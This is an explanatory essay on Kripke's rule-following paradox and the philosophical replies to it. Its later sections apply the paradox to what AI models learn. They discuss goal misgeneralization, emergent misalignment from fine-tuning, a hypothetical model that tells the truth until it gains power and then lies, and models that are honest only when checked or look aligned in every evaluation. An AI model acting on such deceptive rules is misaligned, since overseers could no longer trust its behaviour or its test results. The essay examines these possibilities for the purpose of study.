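Most commentators take Kripke's Wittgenstein to hold that statements about meaning don't state facts. They have another use, perhaps to accept someone into the community. Wright objects that the truth of any statement depends on what it means and on how the world is. If what it means isn't a matter of fact, then whether it is true isn't either. Similarly, if good presentation isn't a matter of fact, and whether an exhibition is worth seeing depends partly on its presentation, then whether it is worth seeing isn't entirely a matter of fact. The view therefore extends from statements about meaning to all statements, including the skeptic's conclusion that there are no meaning facts.

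Boghossian isn't sure that this is a contradiction, since a defender could claim only that the conclusion is assertible. His own objection is about truth. On a thin view of truth, to call a statement true is just to assert it, so any meaningful statement can be true. To single out statements about meaning as stating no facts, Kripke's Wittgenstein therefore needs truth to be a real property that some meaningful statements are unfit to have. But whether a statement has this property depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which statements have the property, so it isn't a real property.

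The assertibility conditions themselves also face a problem. Our past use of "Jones means addition" is as finite as our past use of "+", so it does not settle whether we associate the sentence with these conditions or with others that have matched them up to now. Wright concludes that to accept the skeptical argument "is to uncage a tiger" that nobody can then contain.

It doesn't help either to say that sentences do something other than state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man named Glenn who says "Let's write a fugue!" He presumably speaks correctly if he plans to write a fugue. But his history also fits a rule on which, after a certain future date, he speaks correctly only if he plans to write a novel. Anandi Hattiangadi makes a related objection to theories that explain statements by the states of mind they express. Such theories assume that states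 of mind are about something, so they can't also explain what being about something consists in.

Kripke anticipated part of this. He says that Wittgenstein has to describe our practice in our own language, and that someone could always understand a word like "agreement" in a quus-like way. He thinks this is an objection only if Wittgenstein may not use language at all. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants Wittgenstein to prove from outside language that his words have meanings, but a weaker one to Wright and Boghossian, who argue that his conclusion, if correct, would undermine his own statements.

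The best response is probably the thin view of truth, which Kripke already attributes to Wittgenstein. On that view, if we may assert that Jones means addition by "plus", we may also say that this is true, and even that it is a fact. But then Kripke's Wittgenstein can't say without qualification that there are no facts about meaning.

George Wilson reads the skeptical solution roughly this way. He distinguishes the conclusion that no fact of the kind the skeptic demanded constitutes Jones's meaning addition by "+" from the more radical one that nobody means anything. The first leads to the second only on a picture that Kripke calls classical realism. On Wilson's account of this picture, Jones first singles out a function in thought and then adopts it as the standard for her later uses of "+". The skeptic shows that nobody can do this without already having a language. Wilson rejects the picture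 but still accepts that there are facts about what people mean. He says that what they mean "gets settled only over the course of time".

Wilson's reading removes the contradiction, but critics have argued that his alternative amounts to subjectivism or is defeated by the skeptic's original challenge. The extensionality condition requires that 125 was already the right answer to 68 + 57 before anyone had done the sum, and it is hard to see how it could have been if later practice settles what "+" means.

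Allan Gibbard argues that claims about meaning express something like plans for using words. In a 2018 reply to Hattiangadi, he compares meaning with goodness. Suppose being good consists in being pleasurable. Pleasure is natural and psychologists can study it, but the claim that goodness consists in it may still express an attitude, something like "Hurrah for all and only what's pleasurable". Likewise, meaning addition might consist in some natural property of Jones, while the claim that it does expresses a plan.

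This shows that an expressivist needn't reject every straightforward account of what meaning consists in, but it doesn't identify the natural property that meaning addition consists in. The skeptic has an objection to every candidate proposed so far. Gibbard also needs plans to have definite contents. He can take this for granted in ethics, but here cases like Glenn's fugue are in dispute.

### Why should meaning consist in anything else?

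Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is a state that can't be reduced to any other. Kripke calls this move "desperate" because it leaves the state "completely mysterious". It doesn't explain how Jones could know she is in the state when it has no distinctive feel, or how a finite state of a finite mind could settle the answer to infinitely many sums.

Colin McGinn replied that the lack of a theory of something is a poor reason to doubt that it exists. In his view, the skeptic assumes without argument that meaning must be reducible. Boghossian makes a similar complaint, but finds it implausible that there is a separate basic state for each word. Words get their meanings through a complicated process involving the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and he thinks it is the contents of those beliefs and intentions that we can't reduce. On self-knowledge, he notes that a person looking at an ambiguous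 drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit knows immediately which one she is seeing, although the drawing looks the same. So we may be able to introspect a state that has no feeling of its own.

Wright shows that finite states with endless consequences are familiar. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land. She hasn't thought about each possible trespasser, but her intention covers all of them. She also usually knows what she intends without inferring it from something else, so she has no reason to accept the skeptic's demand that she derive it from other facts.

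To show what is wrong with this demand, Wright applies it to perception. Someone claims to have seen rain yesterday. The skeptic lets him cite damp ground, weather reports and how things now seem in memory, but not simply that he remembers seeing rain. He could have all this evidence without having seen rain. By the reasoning of Kripke's skeptic, there would then be no fact about what he saw, and eventually no facts about what anyone sees. Wright still thinks philosophers must explain how we know our own intentions, but he doesn't think the lack of an explanation is a reason to deny that we have intentions.

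John McDowell rejects an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. If it did, he says, we would need either an endless series of interpretations or a final one that mysteriously can't itself be interpreted. A walker who comes to a signpost normally just goes the way it points, because she has learned the custom of following signposts. Someone who had only acquired a reflex to go that way, without learning the custom, wouldn't be following the sign.

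These replies answer the skeptic's argument. He ruled out several candidates for the fact about what a speaker means, and inferred that there is no such fact. If meaning may be basic, that inference fails unless he can show that a basic state of meaning is impossible. Kripke's remark that such a state would be mysterious doesn't show that.

Someone who accepts everything McDowell says about training can still ask Kripke's question of why Jones's training made 125 the correct answer and not 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the extensionality condition is enough to raise this question, without assuming that understanding is interpretation. McDowell declines to answer because he regards the question as a product of that assumption, which he considers a confusion. He can reasonably decline only if the question makes no sense without the assumption. But it seems to make sense,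 since we can describe quus and ask what rules it out without supposing that Jones interprets anything.

Declining the question also leads to a difficulty. In the volume Verheggen edited, Hattiangadi defends the view that facts about meaning don't depend wholly on physical facts. She accepts that people could mean quaddition by "+" in a world physically identical to ours. Jones's counterpart there would have the same brain and give the same answers throughout her life. A non-reductionist could avoid this result by saying that the physical facts do fix what Jones means, but that leaves the skeptic's question of why they fix plus and not quus.

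Verheggen thinks non-reductionists can say something useful about meaning even if they can't define it in other terms. Following the American philosopher Donald Davidson, she argues that a person can have a language only if they have interacted with someone else and with objects they both respond to, because otherwise the person couldn't be aware that they might be mistaken. This would explain why other people matter to meaning without making majority opinion the standard of correctness.

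### What did Wittgenstein mean?

After stating the paradox in section 201, Wittgenstein adds that if everything can accord with a rule, everything can also conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict. He then writes that "there is a misunderstanding here". He says that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show their grasp by what they do when they follow or break it.

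Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker emphasized this in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They found it incredible that Wittgenstein, who thought philosophical skepticism was nonsense, should have accepted a skeptic's premises. An ordinary skeptic says that we can't be certain what people mean, whereas Kripke's says that nobody means anything. Baker and Hacker called the latter view conceptual nihilism and thought it plainly refuted itself. If Wittgenstein stated the paradox in order to expose a mistake, he did not need a skeptical solution.

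McDowell agrees with Baker and Hacker that Kripke overlooked the point of the passage. But they think a practice requires only that someone act in a regular way on many occasions, which Crusoe could do alone, while McDowell thinks it requires a shared custom. So even if Kripke was wrong about the paradox, he may have been right to give other people a central place.

Wright also cites section 692 as evidence, where Wittgenstein asks whether someone who gave a pupil a rule can correctly say that he meant the pupil to respond in a certain way to a case he hadn't thought of at the time. Wittgenstein answers, "Of course it is correct." A philosopher who thought that no fact settles what we meant could still say this, but he would need to explain it, and Wittgenstein doesn't seem to think it needs a skeptical explanation.

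Kripke's defenders can say that the misunderstanding is classical realism, which Wittgenstein gives up because he accepts that it leads to the paradox. Martin Kusch defends Kripke in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), arguing that many of the objections rest on misreadings. On his reading, the skeptic rejects the idea of a mental state that instructs Jones how to use "+" and that she can cite to justify her answer. If that is all the skeptic rejects, Wittgenstein could reject it too and still believe that people mean things. Kripke's reading is then much easier to reconcile with section 201, but it is also closer to his critics' views.

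Kripke admitted that Wittgenstein would probably not have approved of many of his formulations. This protects him from some complaints about wording, but it helps less with the main dispute. He also wrote, in what he called a bold statement, that Wittgenstein agrees with the skeptic that there is no fact about whether Kripke means plus or quus.

In her introduction to the 2024 Cambridge volume, Verheggen reports that the first commentators almost unanimously rejected Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein. Many philosophers then set Wittgenstein aside and worked on the paradox itself, and more of them have recently gone back to him for an answer. She considers many of the issues "as unresolved as they were when Kripke first introduced them".

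The contributors give Kripke more credit than his first critics did. Marie McGinn thinks he was right to stress the circumstances in which we attribute meanings and the natural agreement in how people act, but wrong to make these part of a skeptical solution. Verheggen thinks Kripke was largely faithful to how Wittgenstein reaches the paradox, and that Wittgenstein dissolves it. In her view, this leaves Wittgenstein with a new problem that Kripke missed, which is how a word's meaning can be so closely tied to use and yet independent of how people happen to use it.

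## Do training data or human choices settle which values an AI should learn?

Developers rarely write out the rules that a modern AI model follows. They train it on examples, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit. The examples are finite, so many rules fit them, just as many rules fit Jones's sums. A developer can ask which rule the model has learned, which rule its designers meant it to learn, and which values people have that a model could learn. Sometimes the developer only lacks evidence for the answer, but in other cases it is doubtful that there is one.

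### What has the model learned?

Suppose we train a small network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. It might store the answers as a table, in which case it could give any answer to 68 + 57. Or it might develop something like the column method and answer 125. Either way, it gets every training example right. Which happens depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning system favor one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. The network's size, layout, starting weights and training procedure all contribute to this bias. For example, a network too small to store 3,249 answers has to find some pattern in them.

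After training, there is a fact about what a language model will do. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and its weights fix the probability of each output for each input. Nobody can test every input, but that is only a lack of evidence, just as there is a fact about how many hairs Caesar had even though nobody can now count them. Kripke's finitude problem still arises for numbers too long for the model to process, but nobody will have to rely on its answers about those numbers.

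It is harder to say whether the model is *adding*, since it may be adding with mistakes or computing some other function correctly. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models an explicit recursive rule for addition. Under this rule, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of its answer, removes the last digits, and repeats until none are left. The models had to write out every step and then the sum. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 to 0. These open models were much less capable than the best systems, so their scores are a poor guide to what those systems can do.

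Barman and colleagues argue that a system which had learned the rule would get worse gradually, as it ran short of memory or precision, whereas models collapse. By that standard the two models differ. If Qwen3-32B were equally likely to make a mistake at each digit, its 90% accuracy at five digits would fall to 48% (0.9 to the power 7) at 35 digits, close to the 39% it scored. By the same calculation, Llama's accuracy would fall from 82% to 25%, but it got nothing right at 35 digits. So Qwen3-32B's decline looks a lot like Jones's trouble with very long sums.

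But Qwen3-32B gave a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, so it usually reached the right answer in some way other than the one in its instructions. A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In another test, the same model wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 word problems and applied it correctly to a matching problem in 181 of those cases. When the researchers extended the scale of the numbers, it applied the formula correctly in only 90.

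A complete account of the weights would explain what Qwen3-32B outputs and how it produces them. It might not show which outputs are mistakes, since that depends on what the model's designers intended, as with Kripke's adding machine. Engineers can build in biases that favor addition. Barman and colleagues examined six ways of doing this, and many of them let models handle longer numbers, but none removed the collapse. Even a bias that did remove it would explain why the model gives sums, but not why sums are correct.

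### Coins and goblins

Reinforcement learning trains a model, often called an agent, by rewarding some outcomes. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played the game well but pursued the wrong goal, often missing the coin and running to the end of the level.

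More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent then learned to reach coins anywhere. Yet those training levels also fit a quus-like rule: get the coin if it is in the last 20%, and otherwise run to the end. The agent didn't learn that rule, so its inductive bias must have partly determined what it learned. Changing the learning algorithm can also change the goal an agent learns. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that earned rewards only in levels with the coin on the right. It kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and came to pursue the coin.

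The coin is the right goal only because the designers meant it to be. Kripke's skeptic would ask what made it true that they meant coins, but for practical purposes we can ask the designers. Other cases are less clear. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find its goal in mazes, and they call its later behavior a failure *if* its designers meant it to collect lines and not gems. Suppose the goal in training was always a yellow line, and the mouse must now choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Wright's landowner had an intention that covered trespassers she had never thought of, but designers who never considered whether color or shape mattered may have no intention that covers this choice. If they have none, further evidence cannot reveal one, even if Kripke's general argument fails.

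Similar questions arise when developers train a language model further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning). In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught models habits such as mentioning goblins. Every training example for a given model began with the same instruction, such as to play a certain character. The goblin examples therefore fit both "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins when you see this instruction". The researchers fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of 15 instructions, four habits and two base models.

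Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to many other instructions, while those learned under some other instructions did not. The researchers could partly predict this before fine-tuning by measuring how far each instruction moved the model's internal state from its default persona, the character it has without special instructions. Instructions that moved it farther produced narrower habits, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

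Zhao and colleagues then changed the model but kept the same examples. After learning sycophancy under a "playful" instruction, the model was sycophantic 26 percentage points more often under that instruction than under others. When they first trained the model to respond to the playful instruction as it would by default, the gap shrank to 5.6 points. So one version of the model learned a narrower rule than the other from identical examples.

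This matters more when the habit is dangerous. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious when the original model's representations of the question and the training data were more similar. They conclude that the model has generalized from its data rather than switched to an evil persona.

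Developers have some control over how far the harm spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models on unsafe medical advice and counted their unsafe answers about do-it-yourself jobs. The models learned the medical habit well with less spread when only the last three layers of the network were adjusted, but not when only the first three were. Changing the pace of training seems to have less effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 learning schedules on one model, none of which taught the narrow task as well with less general misalignment.

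These regularities may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the effect to differences in response length. After they evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned. Even so, this is ordinary uncertainty about what a machine will do, and experiments are reducing it.

### Truthful until a set date

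The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) thinks experiments can never sufficiently narrow down which values an AI has learned. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he says a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. The results of every test before that date fit both rules. The date has now passed, but a later one would work as well, just as Kripke's skeptic can always raise the threshold in quus. Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that the problem has been solved.

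Tests can't logically exclude the lying rule, but Arvan's conclusion requires the rule to be likely, not just possible. The number of lying rules doesn't make lying likely, even though there are infinitely many of them, one for each date on which the lying could start, and only one rule of always telling the truth. We could give the truthful rule a probability of 1/2, the rule that switches to lying tomorrow 1/4, the one that switches the day after 1/8, and so on. The lying rules would then have a total probability of 1/2. Other assignments would make that total close to 0 or close to 1. If the number of rules did settle the matter, it would also be almost certain that a pocket calculator will start giving 5 for every sum on some future date.

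We need to know how likely training is to produce each rule, which depends on inductive bias. Training is unlikely to produce a rule that switches from honesty to lying on an arbitrary date, because nothing rewards the model for attending to the date. A rule such as "tell the truth when someone might be checking" is more worrying, since it can earn at least as much reward as honesty. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026, describes this danger in *Returning to ARC*. Penalties for bad behavior may produce models that try harder to avoid the penalties, and a model that wanted to be widely deployed would look aligned in every evaluation. He says that we have "only very crude tools" for controlling how models generalize.

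Researchers could also look inside the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind honest and deceptive behavior should differ, even if the behavior so far is the same. Arvan replies that researchers can study a model's workings in only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. But a model that will start lying on a certain date must contain something that responds to the date, and someone who fully understood its mechanism could find this before the date arrived. Nobody yet has that understanding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that research on models' inner workings is very far from giving the necessary confidence, and Christiano gives his own project about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman.

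Verification also has mathematical limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews results that count against any general procedure for certifying that a system is aligned in open-ended conditions. But it adds that these results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

If Arvan's argument worked, it would also rule out trusting people. The behavior of someone who has been honest all her life also fits the rule "be honest until you have enough power to get away with lying". Arvan seems partly to accept this, since he says we can align AI adequately only as we align people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. But our only evidence that deterrence works is a finite record, which also fits "deterrence works until next January". If such a record can justify relying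 on the police, a finite record of tests can in principle justify relying on a model.

Arvan has a stronger point that doesn't depend on gerrymandered rules. No AI has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave with it. We have seen many people gain power, and some of them change. With AI we can only extrapolate from simulations and situations with much lower stakes, which a model may be able to distinguish from having real power over humanity.

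### Does Jones prefer tea?

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to teach a model what people value from what they do. The model infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't identify this function. They describe a person using both a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

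For example, suppose that Jones chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, so that they usually choose what they want more but sometimes slip. In a simple version of this model,

odds of choosing tea over coffee = exp(b × (reward of tea − reward of coffee))

where b measures how reliably she chooses what she wants. Her odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so b times the difference in reward must be 2.2.

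| Planner | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | What Jones wants |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 2.2 | tea |
| b = 2 | 1.1 | tea |
| b = −1 | −2.2 | coffee |
| picks tea 90% of the time, whatever she wants | 0 | neither more than the other |

Jones wants tea whether b = 1 or b = 2, so the difference between them is harmless here. If b = −1, she wants coffee and reliably picks the drink she wants less. An assistant that acted on this reading would bring her coffee every morning. Offering her juice or cocoa wouldn't rule out this reading, because reversing the sign of b and of every reward leaves all her choices the same. Asking her wouldn't rule it out either, because her answer is more behavior, and a planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants.

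Like Kripke's skeptic, Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer all the evidence of the permitted kind, so their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Because one might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward function is the true one, they also consider simplicity, which Kripke had set aside. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

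Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Jones wants from its opposite. Worse, simplicity favors pairs that nobody would accept. Any candidate pair must generate her behavior, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. We can get very close to that minimum by taking the shortest program and adding a line that assigns her no wants, so that she simply acts this way. We could equally well add a line that makes her want to do exactly what she does at each moment, so that she never makes a mistake.

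A realistic account has to include more, such as which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann give this as one reason to think the realistic pair is complex, but they conjecture this rather than prove it. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, much as the length of a definition of plus depends on the available words. But the problem of reversed signs remains in any language where it is easy to add a minus sign.

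Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation can't supply. If we assume that b is positive, we can infer that Jones wants tea. If we assume that b is 1, we can also infer that the difference in reward is 2.2. Stronger assumptions can make more of the reward function identifiable. They cite work from 2016 showing that if people always chose optimally, watching them in every possible kind of environment would leave only harmless ambiguities, such as the choice of scale. But real people don't always choose optimally, and someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may not want to smoke.

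This result is about behavior, so, like Quine's, it leaves open whether something inside Jones settles what she wants. In 1974, David Lewis posed the wider problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, hopes to solve a version of it for AI systems, whose workings we can record almost completely. A complete theory of how physical states get their content would let us read off a system's goals, but nobody has one. Chalmers mentions a classic principle on which, roughly, a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This implies that Jones wants tea, but it does so by ruling out b = −1, as a normative assumption does.

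Such an assumption may be correct, and if it is, there is a fact about what Jones wants. But predictions won't reveal an incorrect one. Tomorrow's weather can be evidence against a wrong theory of the weather, whereas a model in which Jones wants coffee can predict her choices exactly as well as one in which she wants tea. So values have no ground truth of the kind that tests empirical theories, and an AI could become extremely good at prediction without learning what to aim for. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped explaining anything, but someone who wants to prevent suffering can't drop the idea of suffering for that reason, and may have to decide how it applies to creatures nobody has met.

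A follower of Wittgenstein might look for the missing assumptions in shared practice. People follow instructions in similar ways because they were trained similarly and keep correcting one another, so perhaps models need to take part in a practice like this. Shared practice works well in Jones's case, since everyone treats regularly choosing tea as a sign of liking it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must share such assumptions, or their judgments of one another wouldn't match as often as they do. Barman and colleagues point out that a community keeps correcting a speaker, while a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Developers could reduce this difference by continuing to correct models after release.

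Practice helps less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also affect what people say they value. If Jones ranks privacy above safety when asked about privacy first, but safety above privacy when asked about safety first, there may be no fact about which she values more. A developer training a model on her answers still has to decide which to use.
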